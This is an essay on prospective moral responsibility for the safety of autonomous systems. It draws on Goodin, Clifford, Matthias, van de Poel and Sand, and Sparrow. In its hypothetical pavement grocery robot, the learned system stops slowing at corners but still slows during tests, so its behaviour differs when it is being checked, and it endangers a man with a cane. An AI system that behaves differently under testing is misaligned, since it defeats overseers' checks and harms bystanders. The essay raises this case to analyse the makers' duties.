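# Prospective moral responsibility for the future safety of autonomous systems

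## Responsibility for what will happen and for what has happened

Prospective moral responsibility for the safety of autonomous systems is the obligation to make sure that such systems will be safe. The people who design, build, approve and run them owe this to anyone the systems could hurt. The obligation starts well before any accident. Makers need good grounds for believing a system is safe when they release it, and operators must keep those grounds sound for as long as it runs. Retrospective responsibility, the more familiar kind, concerns who has to explain harm that has already happened, who deserves blame for it and who pays.

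For driverless vehicles, parts of the prospective duty are becoming law. In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. A manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk, as UN News (2026) reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. It must also maintain an audited safety management system throughout the system's life, and monitor and report how its vehicles perform on the road. The moral duty can extend further than the legal one, because a company might satisfy its regulator and still know of a danger that the regulator missed.

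### What makes a system autonomous

An autonomous system is a machine that makes and carries out decisions without direct human control at the time. People choose the machine's purpose, build it and may be able to switch it off, but nobody is driving when a driverless taxi decides to brake. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) treat autonomy as a spectrum in *Mind the Gaps*. It runs from advisory systems, such as clinical software that makes a recommendation for a clinician to act on, up to systems such as driverless taxis, where people hand over both the decision and the action.

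Some safety engineers avoid the word "autonomy". *Closing the Gaps*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, refers instead to levels of automation, because "autonomy" might suggest that a system can adapt its own goals. The institute's engineers think that a system that did adapt its goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open, changing surroundings. A driverless car raises little concern about this, because a passenger sets the destination. AI agents, which are language models with access to tools and services, raise more concern. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts them as a new kind of autonomous system because they can pursue complex goals independently over long periods.

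### Two directions of responsibility

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Responsibility* uses the example of a ship's captain to distinguish two senses of the word. A captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, meaning that the captain has to look after it. If the ship sinks, people will hold the captain responsible for the wreck, which is a judgment about what the captain did. The two senses are connected, since we tend to hold people responsible when they have neglected their responsibilities, but a captain in mid-voyage has only the first kind of responsibility, and already has it in full.

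Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) brought this distinction to safety engineers in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*. They define prospective responsibility as a duty to maintain or bring about some state of affairs, such as safety, and retrospective responsibility as accountability or liability for something that has already happened, such as an injury. They say philosophers have been preoccupied with the retrospective kind, often out of worry about blaming people unfairly. Other writers call the prospective kind "forward-looking" or "active" responsibility. Much of it comes with a job, and Porter and her co-authors call that part role-responsibility, a term they take from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

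Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, show that prospective and retrospective responsibility differ in standpoint rather than grammatical tense. Suppose a taxi company's lawyers ask in March who would be to blame if one of its cars ran a red light and caused a collision in June. Their question is about the future, but it is retrospective because they imagine looking back on the collision when it is too late to prevent it. An investigator who asks in June what the company ought to have been doing in March is asking a prospective question about the past. The investigator has to answer it as if the collision had not yet happened. This is hard to do after seeing the wreckage, but it matters a good deal when judging after a failure whether the duty was met.

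### Explaining, deserving blame and paying

When people ask who is responsible for an accident, they tend to treat several questions as one. *The Food Warden* (Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel, 2017), a study of a proposed freshness sensor for packaged meat, lists three retrospective responsibilities, and someone can have one without another. Accountability is the obligation to account for an action or outcome. Liability is the obligation to repair the damage or compensate for it. Blameworthiness means that blame would be appropriate, whether or not anyone assigns it.

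Van de Poel and Sand use an example to distinguish accountability, blameworthiness and liability. You are talking to someone and suddenly slap her in the face. She is entitled to ask why, because a reasonable suspicion that you were in control of your hand is enough to make you accountable. You reply that you have a condition that causes unpredictable seizures. If that is true, she should not blame you, though she was still entitled to an explanation. If the slap has seriously hurt her, you ought to help her and call a doctor once you have regained control of yourself, so you can be liable for an injury for which you are not to blame.

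Philosophers disagree about that last step. Van de Poel and Sand report that Hart tied moral liability to blame, while the legal philosopher Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm could sometimes suffice. Everyday judgment seems to favour Honoré. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop. He could have ruled out the accident only by staying out, but most people would still say that he owes the owner something, because otherwise she bears the whole loss. The law goes further, and Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, an essay on engineers' responsibility, points to strict liability, which requires causing harm but no fault, and to vicarious liability, where the fault lies with someone else, such as an employee.

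Davis also points out that accountability and liability look forward in one sense. He glosses them as "you should explain" and "you should pay", and both tell somebody to do something from now on. He is right, and "backward-looking" is a loose description of them. But explaining and paying respond to an injury that has already happened, whereas prospective responsibility concerns whether an injury happens at all. A taxi company could answer every question about a collision and compensate everyone it hurt, yet still fail in its prospective duty by sending the same car out the next morning with the same defect.

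### Seeing to it that a system is safe

Porter and colleagues closed their 2018 paper by applying retrospective and prospective responsibility to autonomous systems. Looking back, people need to know how far they can trace a failure to a fault in design, engineering or use. Looking ahead, the problem is "how to determine confidence in autonomous systems in order to assure their future safety". They say almost nothing else about this second problem, since most of the paper concerns retrospective responsibility. But framing it in terms of confidence changes the problem engineers face, because engineers deciding whether to release a vehicle cannot observe its future safety and can act only on their confidence that it will be safe. Their obligation to ensure safety therefore becomes, in large part, an obligation to have good grounds for believing the vehicle will be safe.

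Confidence is only part of the obligation, because confidence alone prevents nothing. For the rest, van de Poel and Sand build on a 1995 account by the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Goodin argued that being responsible for an outcome X means having to see to it that X, and he wrote, "It is not enough that X occurs." The responsible person must at least satisfy herself that some process is at work that will bring X about, check from time to time that it is still working as expected, and alter or replace it when it no longer seems likely to succeed.

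For a driverless taxi service, the three parts come out roughly like this:

| Goodin's requirement | Before release | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy yourself that a process will bring the result about | Work out what could go wrong, design against it, test, and argue that the result is safe enough | Do the same again for each new software version, city or season |
| Check that the process still works | Check that the tests still resemble the streets where the cars will drive | Watch how the cars drive, including near misses and complaints |
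| Change it when it does not | Redesign the system, or narrow the conditions in which it may operate | Repair, restrict or withdraw the fleet |

Assigning the first part to the developers and the other two to the operators would be a mistake, as the table shows. A repair in service changes the process, and somebody then has to be satisfied about the repaired version too. The UN rules cover the first two parts fairly directly. According to *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal published by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must validate the system in virtual, track and real-world tests, document a comprehensive safety case, and take part in monitoring and reporting after deployment. These summaries cover the third part less clearly. A manufacturer can report a fault faithfully and do nothing about it, so much depends on how seriously the manufacturer treats monitoring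 results in its safety management system.

Goodin's account also gives the responsible person some discretion. She does not have to produce the result herself, and nobody prescribes the exact steps. Van de Poel and Sand see this discretion as the reason to speak of a responsibility here rather than a duty to perform particular acts. The discretion also makes the obligation more demanding in one respect, because following instructions may not be enough to fulfil it. An engineer who runs every test on a mandatory list, but knows of a danger that none of the tests would reveal, has not seen to it that the car is safe.

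Van de Poel and Sand use the director of a public transport company to explain how much others can expect of someone who is responsible for a future outcome. The director's responsibility is to see to it that passengers travel safely. We expect the director to make sure that the company hires qualified drivers, instructs them to drive safely, buys safe vehicles, and regularly inspects and maintains them. In normal circumstances, these measures would guarantee the passengers' safety. We do not expect the director to prevent every possible accident, since a storm or a terrorist attack may cause one despite the best precautions. If that happens, a director who took these measures has still fully met the responsibility, even though the passengers were not safe. The accident also does not show that it was a mistake to give the director that responsibility.

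The example also applies to driverless fleets, but there it is harder to say which circumstances are abnormal. A storm and a terrorist come from outside the company, and everyone can see that they are exceptional. When a driverless car fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle across the road, the failure comes from the company's own product, and people do push bicycles across roads. The company cannot treat that failure as an abnormal circumstance merely because its engineers had not thought of it. Much of the work before release is therefore to state what the normal circumstances are. Engineers do this by defining an operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which they design the system and a regulator approves it. The director can also rely on driving tests and licences, which other people have long used to judge human drivers, whereas the makers of driverless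 software have to work out what would qualify it to drive.

### The shipowner's sincere belief

Goodin requires the responsible person to satisfy herself that the process will work, but some people are easily satisfied. The English mathematician William Clifford discussed such a person in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877).

Clifford's shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old, was not especially well built, and has often needed repairs. Others have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. This makes him unhappy, and he considers an expensive overhaul. But he tells himself that the ship has come safely through many voyages and storms, that Providence will surely protect these families, and that doubting the honesty of builders and contractors is ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is seaworthy. It sinks in mid-ocean,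 and he collects the insurance.

Clifford finds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. He grants that the owner's belief was sincere but says that sincerity cannot help him, because he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was ...". The owner had reached his belief by stifling doubts he should have investigated. Clifford says he would be just as guilty if the ship had been sound and had made this voyage and many more safely. He would merely not have been found out. The transport director is in the opposite position, since he does everything required and there is still an accident. In both cases, an observer cannot tell from the outcome whether the person met the duty.

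Clifford himself raises the objection that the shipowner's wrong lay in sending the ship out, not in believing it was safe, since an owner can have his ship inspected however certain he feels. Clifford accepts this point but considers it insufficient, because a person who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold one, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. The same concern applies to a team testing its own product close to a launch date, and it is a reason to have people who do not share the team's hopes review its grounds for believing the product is safe.

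Clifford went on to a much broader conclusion, that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Matthew Arnold and others criticized this claim sharply, as Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, and it helped to prompt William James's reply, "The Will to Believe", twenty years later. The duty to assure safety needs only the narrower claim that the shipowner did wrong, because his belief decided whether other people would risk their lives and he chose not to look into the matter when he could have. One can accept that claim and still allow people much freedom in their private convictions.

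Two other remarks in Clifford's essay apply to machines that stay in service for years. He says that nobody may inquire once and then treat the matter as settled, because either the earlier inquiry answers a new doubt or that inquiry was incomplete. He also allows that it is often our duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting and watching the results is how we get better evidence. His standard therefore does not forbid every new technology, but the second remark does not settle how much risk the people gathering evidence may impose on everyone else.

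### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety engineers call the work that the shipowner skipped "assurance". *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) defines assurance as the general activity of providing justified confidence in some property of interest, most commonly safety. Confidence that a system is safe enough is justified when it rests on evidence and reasoning that warrant it, and the shipowner's confidence did not.

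A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For a driverless taxi, one hazard is that the car mistakes a pedestrian for part of the background and drives on. Engineers can reduce the danger by adding a second type of sensor, lowering the speed, or keeping the taxi out of places where it makes this mistake. Each measure helps, but none eliminates the danger. Residual risk is what remains after the engineers have taken all their measures. Calling a system safe therefore always means calling some residual risk acceptable, and engineers are not entitled to decide alone whether it is. Fraunhofer IKS describes governments and public authorities as representing society's expectations in this decision when they write standards and regulations.

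The makers set out their grounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument covers only that use and environment, so a sound case for taxis at low speed in a dry, well-mapped city does not justify confidence in the same taxis in snow. Writing the argument down also lets other people look for weak steps, which they cannot do with a private conviction. If Clifford's shipowner had been required to write out why he thought his ship was sound, a reader would have seen that he was relying partly on Providence.

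### What machine learning changes

Assurance is much older than driverless cars, and engineers know how to do it for most machines. Porter and colleagues described the usual sequence in 2018. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system, listing its main parts, its functions and its connections to other systems. They then look for hazards within that boundary and grade the risks. They add safety functions, which must be more dependable where the risk is greater, and test the finished system against its safety requirements. When a manufacturer builds many vehicles of one type, an authority examines the first, and if the factory works properly, everyone can expect the rest to behave the same way. The sequence relies on engineers specifying in advance what the machine should do, and on the machine continuing to do it.

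Machine learning undermines the first of these assumptions. No one can write down rules that pick out every pedestrian in every picture, so engineers train a model on examples instead. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because engineers must now demonstrate that the model has learned the behaviour they wanted. They give the example of two consecutive video frames that look identical to a person. In the first, the model gives an 83% probability that part of the picture contains a pedestrian. In the second, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being human and a 67% probability of being a road sign. A model can make this kind of error without malfunctioning, but Burton and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers only hazards that arise from malfunction.

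The environment adds to the difficulty, because a car in a city meets an open-ended variety of situations, while engineers can list the few that a caged factory robot will meet. The city also keeps changing, partly because people change their behaviour once there are driverless cars around. A driverless car has no human driver to handle whatever the engineers left out. A car that only assists its driver can often hand back control or switch off a faulty function, but Burton and colleagues point out that a fully driverless car needs instructions even for situations in which no completely safe option exists.

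If each copy of a system keeps learning from its own surroundings, approving the first vehicle gives little assurance about the thousandth. Porter and colleagues describe this using the philosophical distinction between a type, here the common design, and its tokens, the individual machines. Their example is a personalised healthcare system whose advice depends on what it has learned about one patient since it was installed. When such a system gives bad advice, its makers may not be able to tell whether the design or the learning was at fault, and so may not know whether to recall one machine or all of them. The problem is milder when a company fixes the model before release and sends identical updates to every vehicle, because the copies stay alike, but each update still replaces the version that the authority examined.

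In 2018 Porter and colleagues wrote that no established safety engineering framework existed for autonomous systems. The 2026 UN regulations provide one for driving, at least in the sense that manufacturers now have common requirements to meet. The uncertainty that the 2018 paper described remains, and it affects moral responsibility as well as engineering. If the makers can neither settle in advance what a system will do nor explain how it reaches its decisions, they have lost some of the control that moral responsibility is usually thought to require. Porter and colleagues called the result a moral responsibility gap. They were thinking mainly of blame, and a driver who could not have stopped the car is a poor target for blame. But a company that cannot fully control its cars may still be responsible for seeing to it that they are safe, depending on how much control that responsibility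 requires.

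## Whether engineers can owe safety for a system they do not fully control

Suppose a company makes a small wheeled robot that carries groceries along city pavements. The robot keeps learning after its release, adjusting its driving to arrive on time and save battery. After a few months, one robot has learned that pedestrians step aside when it approaches quickly, and it has stopped slowing down at corners. The engineers did not program this behaviour, and their tests did not reveal it because the robot still slowed down during them. The habit causes no trouble until the robot meets a man with a cane who cannot step aside.

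A short argument suggests that the company never owed this man safety in the first place:

1. Nobody can owe what they cannot bring about.
2. The makers of a learning system can neither fully control nor fully foresee what it will do.
3. So the makers cannot owe anyone the system's safety.

The conclusion is hard to accept, because a company could then shed its duty by keeping less control. Yet both premises look sound. The claim that nobody can owe what they cannot bring about is a form of the principle that "ought" implies "can", and the company's engineers would agree that they cannot foresee everything the robot will do. The argument's weak point is its unstated and undefended assumption that bringing about safety takes full control and full foresight.

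### The control and epistemic conditions

Philosophers have worked out what responsibility requires mainly by thinking about blame. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what they have relevant control over. Under the epistemic condition, they are responsible only for what they knew or should have known. Porter and colleagues trace this way of thinking to Aristotle, who held that we can praise or blame people only for actions that they themselves cause and perform knowingly. Because the epistemic condition includes what people should have known, the company could not plead ignorance if it had never looked at how its robots drive after a month on the street.

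Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that whoever we blame must be a moral agent, meaning someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Their working assumption is that autonomous machines are not moral agents, which would rule out blaming the machines.

It is harder to say how much control is enough. Van de Poel and Sand start from the distinction between regulative control and guidance control drawn by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Someone has regulative control over an outcome if she could have made things turn out differently. Guidance control is weaker and requires only that her action comes from her own capacity to respond to reasons, and that the outcome responds in the right way to her action.

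The phrase "in the right way" raises a difficulty, which van de Poel and Sand illustrate with a case from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. None of the three could have saved the lake by holding back, so a strict test would clear them all, which seems wrong. Van de Poel and Sand suggest asking instead whether the person's action would have made a difference in at least one possible scenario. They admit that this may be too lenient. Still, if something like it is right, an engineer on a large team does not fail the control condition just because colleagues would have shipped the robot anyway.

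### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility for some of what learning machines do. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do in normal use, which gives the operator control over it. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible because everyone knows that candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects candles to do that.

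Matthias's closest example to the grocery robot is a robot pet, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO dog, that changes its gait to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery, and while running around the apartment it collides with a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the growing class of such cases, in which our usual ways of assigning responsibility would be unjust because nobody had enough control over what the machine did.

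Matthias argues that some methods do not allow the manufacturer to remove all errors in advance. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and keeps those that score well. If it does so while in service, errors are part of how it learns, and the designer has to permit them. One of Matthias's examples is the lift system of an office tower, which has to detect a week-long conference on the 34th floor, keep idle lifts waiting there, and stop doing so when the conference ends. Even a mathematical proof that the lifts will approach the best possible overall performance would not rule out mistakes along the way.

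Two of Matthias's footnotes show that his argument is about blame. In one, he considers a statistical assurance, such as that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their optimum, and dismisses it because it doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle responsibility. An executive who missed a meeting because the lift never came would probably agree, but such figures are a large part of what someone deciding whether to release the system can know. In the other footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". That point is the one that matters for prospective responsibility. An engineer may deserve no blame for the robot's gallop and still have owed the family some protection against whatever gait it might learn.

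Porter and colleagues divide the loss of control into a loss of causal control, over what the system does, and a loss of epistemic control, over how it does it. Giving a driverless car the ability to overtake is an example of causal control, and understanding how the car will use that ability is an example of epistemic control. The grocery robot's engineers have lost some of both, since they did not design it to drive at people and may be unable to explain how it came to do so.

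Regaining control can mean losing some of a system's benefits. Porter and colleagues imagine engineers capping how much exercise a personalised healthcare system may recommend. The cap prevents some harm, but it may also rule out advice that no designer had thought of and that would have been safer or more effective for a particular patient. They still think that both engineers and users have a prospective duty to give a learning system exemplary training data, but add that an accountability gap remains if unexplained harm follows anyway.

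Writers disagree about whether unpredictability affects the duties that come with a job. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, argues that the alleged responsibility gap concerns only blame and punishment, and that developers whose systems are hard to predict must think even more carefully than other designers about undesirable effects. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that in some AI cases nobody has the relevant role, such as when driverless cars make errors their developers could not reasonably predict. Perhaps nobody has a duty to answer for each thing a car does, as a commander does for soldiers. But developers still have a duty to look for errors even when they could not have foreseen a particular one, just as food inspectors have to check tins because they cannot know in advance which will be bad.

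### When people fail to see the duty

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four problems. Three concern blame or explanation after the event. The fourth, the "active responsibility gap", is that people who design, control or use AI may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to act on their prospective obligations.

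One of their examples is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that limiting their harm to people's well-being, privacy or political freedom is not her job. They also describe military personnel who know that international law governs their new AI weapon but use it illegally, because their training was poor or they could not resist pressure from their superiors. Engineers may have a problem like the manager's. They often work on joint projects between universities and companies, and may not know whether they are supposed to act as scientists, technicians or business people.

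None of this supports the claim that engineers cannot owe safety. The manager can fall short of an obligation only because she has one. She and the soldiers need education and enough backing to resist the people around them, not an excuse. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the more easily people can avoid blame for bad outcomes, the less incentive they have to work for a high level of safety. That should worry anyone who wants to keep blame and prevention entirely separate, because a gap in blame could leave the duty in force and still make people less likely to carry it out.

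### A known process and the means to intervene

Van de Poel and Sand deny that owing safety takes full control. Being able to ensure an outcome whatever happens would amount to regulative control, and hardly anyone who runs anything has that. As with their transport director, it is enough to be able to ensure the outcome in normal circumstances. They propose two conditions for properly attributing a forward-looking responsibility to someone:

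- She knows at least one feasible process that results in the outcome.
- She can monitor that process and intervene in it when necessary, so that in normal circumstances she can ensure that it takes place and produces the outcome.

The conditions do not require her to have a backup process in case something blocks the one she is relying on, or to predict everything the system does. The grocery company might satisfy both conditions without guessing that a robot would learn to drive at people, provided it could notice such changes and reverse them before they hurt anyone.

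This shifts the difficulty to what "knows" and "normal" mean. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar complaint against Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who pointed out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but whether we can set such standards for AI is still in dispute. A company that only hopes its mixture of training, testing and monitoring will keep pedestrians safe does not yet know a process that does so. It would then seem that nobody can properly assign it that responsibility, so the company again owes less because it knows less.

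Van de Poel and Sand's separate account of *taking* responsibility offers a partial solution. Suppose a resident worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no power to install speed bumps, so others could not reasonably make her responsible for safe streets, which are the council's job. But if the council does nothing, she may take responsibility herself, then organise her neighbours or run for election to gain the control she lacks. The conditions for taking responsibility are looser than those for being made responsible. She must reasonably believe that she knows, or can find out, a feasible process for achieving the result. There must also be supervisory activities through which someone could monitor and steer that process, and she must reasonably believe that she has, or can acquire, control over them.

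Usually nobody is obliged to take on this responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand compare it to a promise, which people should not make if they cannot keep it. Taking it on can become obligatory, though, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has capabilities that others lack, and how closely the person is connected with the problem. A robot maker would find it hard to claim to be a bystander, since it understands the software better than anyone and the robots are its own.

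The company differs from the resident because it would be creating the danger. She takes on a danger that other people created, and if she fails, the street is no worse than before. Like a research team, the company may commit to making pavement robots safe before it knows how, but that commitment does not entitle it to put them on the pavement in the meantime.

### Release as a decision

Another reply to the original argument starts from the fact that the company only partly controls how the robot behaves but has almost complete control over whether it is on the pavement at all. People build autonomous systems, decide where to use them, and decide whether to keep a means of stopping them. Those who worry that such a system will be out of reach once it is running tend to overlook this, and talk as though these systems arrived in society by themselves. Putting a machine beyond one's own control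 is an act for which one can be responsible. If a robot of unknown origin appeared on the street, we would still expect people with the right skills to check on it and try to stop it, and it would be odd to expect less of those who had sent it.

Matthias argued that society has little choice about using machines that learn, because planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for machines with fixed programs, and most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. But society still has a choice, even if nearly everyone would make it the same way. And while his argument may hold for medical diagnosis, it is a poor defence of a grocery robot that learns on the street to save a couple of minutes per delivery.

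A better objection comes from the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. If makers have most control just before release, that is also when they know least. One answer is that assessing a technology involves more than forecasting its consequences. Police forces that bought software to predict where crime would occur could have asked in advance, without forecasting arrests, what it would mean to send more officers into neighbourhoods with a history of discrimination. The grocery company can likewise ask what it would be like for people with poor sight to share a pavement with quiet machines. Asking such questions will reveal hazards that engineers might overlook, but it cannot establish how often the robot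 will hit someone. This answer therefore shows that makers owe something at release, but not that they can get good grounds for believing the system safe.

Gong (2025) applies a similar idea to retrospective responsibility. When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong would assign responsibility primarily to people who earlier used their control, intentionally and voluntarily, in a way that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong argues that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person. Matthias, by contrast, treated the loss of control as a reason to excuse people. However, the requirement of personal benefit seems better suited to deciding who should pay for harm than who should prevent it. A charity that released the same robot to bring free food to housebound people would expose pedestrians to the same danger and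 owe them the same care.

### Control gaps and the duty of moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, although it is impossible to blame any human being for it. If the machine itself is not a candidate for blame, they argue, the two halves of this definition contradict each other:

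1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.

The step from having a reason to being able to act on it is the weakest. It rests on the principle that "reason implies can", so nobody has a reason to do the impossible. This is plausible for many practical decisions, since nobody has a reason to jump to the moon, however useful it would be to get there. It is less plausible for apologies. Someone who wronged a friend who has since died seems to have a reason to apologise, and the situation is painful partly because they can't. People who believe in responsibility gaps can say the same about blame. They can also question the link between fittingness and reasons, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks build into their use of the word "fitting". Matthias could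 also restate the worry without claiming that blame is fitting, by saying that it is bad for a society to have many injuries for which nobody can justly answer.

*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) also attributes responsibility gaps to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. But the duty to make systems safe depends little on how this dispute is resolved.

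Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's positive proposal can stand without the incoherence argument. They say that an agent has a control gap when its actual causal control is less than the moral control that it "should have or emulate", whether or not anyone is to blame for an accident. "Emulate" covers machines with no grasp of morality. A robot cannot care about a man with a cane, but it can slow down for him as a considerate person would. As in *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023), they tie the required level of control to risk, so that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses risks to others that are morally unacceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver has a control gap before he hits anyone. So does a robot that drives too fast at corners but has not yet hit anyone, and its makers are in much the same position as Clifford's shipowner would have been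 if his ship had come safely into port.

The people who make the machine's operation possible, including its designers, manufacturers and regulators, therefore have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control, which requires them to ensure that there is no such gap. It is a second-order duty because it requires them to enable the machine to do what it ought to do, such as not running into people. So the makers of a learning system cannot cite their lack of control as a reason why they owe nothing, because they have a duty to fix that lack.

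Because "ought" implies "can", makers have a duty to ensure that a machine has as much control as it needs only if they are able to do so. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that makers can raise the machine's control by turning it into a full moral agent or by giving human operators meaningful control over it, which requires operators to understand how it works and how to influence it. Makers can also lower the control the machine needs by surrounding it with safety barriers or by restricting the circumstances in which it operates. Any of these measures might fail in a particular case, but before release makers can always restrict the machine completely by leaving it switched off, so they never owe the impossible.

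Under this definition, a robot whose battery is liable to catch fire has a control gap however well it drives, because it poses an unacceptable risk. This is odd, since "control" then means little more than acceptable safety. It hardly affects what makers owe, because they owe pedestrians protection from fires too. But an engineer who learns only that a robot has a control gap still knows little about what to repair.

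### Sparrow's case against deployment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that armies should not deploy fully autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned buyers that this could happen, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer who orders artillery fire does, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and Sparrow does not believe that machines ever will in the relevant way. Using the weapon is therefore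 unfair either to the people it kills, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for them.

The conclusion depends on Sparrow's premise that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible, but think that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer in advance to answer for whatever the robot does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, but it would make the robot safer only if the volunteer insisted on finding out what the robot might do.

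Sparrow's premise is hard to apply to autonomous grocery delivery. A weapon's users owe the dead someone who will answer for their deaths because they decided that people would die, whereas a delivery company has made no such decision. Outside war, societies accept that some accidents are nobody's fault and share the cost, as Matthias observed about a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole in a sandstorm. Sparrow accepts that even in war there will occasionally be deaths for which nobody can answer, but he objects to weapons that make this typical.

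### What the robot's maker should do

The grocery company could stop the learning, narrow the area in which the robots drive, add supervision, or hold the robots back.

Van de Poel and Sand's conditions most directly support freezing the software between updates. If each robot learns on its own street, the company's tests apply to a version that no longer exists, so it is hard to say that the company knows a process that keeps pedestrians safe. If the robots instead only record what they meet, and engineers use the recordings to train the next version, test it, and send it to the whole fleet, the company has a process it can inspect and stop. Freezing can also create danger, because a robot that learned the pavements in summer may drive badly on wet leaves until the next update. The company could leave the learning on and still meet the conditions if it tested every robot's current software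 each night and restored the previous version whenever a robot failed. This works only if the tests are frequent enough to keep up with the changes, since a robot can form a dangerous habit in an afternoon.

Thinking of release as a decision changes what the company has to justify, though it gives the engineers no technical guidance. The company chooses every morning to leave the learning on, so it should be able to explain what the learning is for. Saving a few minutes per delivery would not justify much extra danger to people who didn't order anything.

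On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account, the company could let the robots go on learning and reduce how much control the robots need. It might keep them to a business park with wide paths, or fit a speed limiter that the learning software cannot alter. Halving a robot's speed cuts its energy in a collision to a quarter, whatever it has learned. The original argument does not account for this kind of control, in which engineers limit the harm a robot can do even though they cannot predict its behaviour. But such limits work only against hazards that somebody has thought of. For example, a slow robot that stops across a dropped kerb may force a wheelchair user into the road.

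Their account also supports human supervision, if the supervisors can do something useful. Matthias considered supervision impossible where a machine has better information than its operator or acts too fast for its operator. A remote operator watching thirty robots will not prevent a collision that happens in a second, but might well notice over a week that one robot has begun to take corners faster, and order it back to the depot.

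If the company can do none of this adequately, it should withhold the robot, because nothing forces it to sell one and doing so would expose pedestrians to a danger it has no known way of managing. This argument does not depend on Sparrow's premise about just wars, but his reasoning does suggest that it is useful to ask before launch who could fairly be held responsible for an injury. If everyone at the company could truthfully say that the robot's behaviour was beyond their control, the company has a reason to wait.

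The company may also have enough control overall but distribute it badly. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into an epistemic responsibility gap, which is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment, which is a fault in how people and machines share control. At the grocery company, customer service staff may hear from pedestrians that the robots have become pushy, but only the engineers can retrain the robots and only a manager can order them off the street. Together, these people could have protected the man with the cane, but none of them could have done it alone.

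## Dividing the duty among the people who build, run and regulate a system

At the grocery robot company, the people who heard about the danger could not fix it. A large developer has the same problem on a bigger scale, because hundreds of people each control a small part of the result, and some of them work for suppliers. Saying that "the company" owes pedestrians safety does little to protect them until particular people know which part of the work is theirs.

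### Hart's senses of responsibility

H.L.A. Hart explained the different meanings of "responsible" with the story of a drunken sea captain, which opens the discussion in *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always said the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and the courts held him responsible for the deaths.

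Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties attached to a position, such as captain. Causal responsibility requires only helping to bring something about, so a storm can have it as well as a person. Capacity responsibility is being of sound enough mind to answer for one's actions, and liability responsibility is being open to punishment, blame or a claim for damages.

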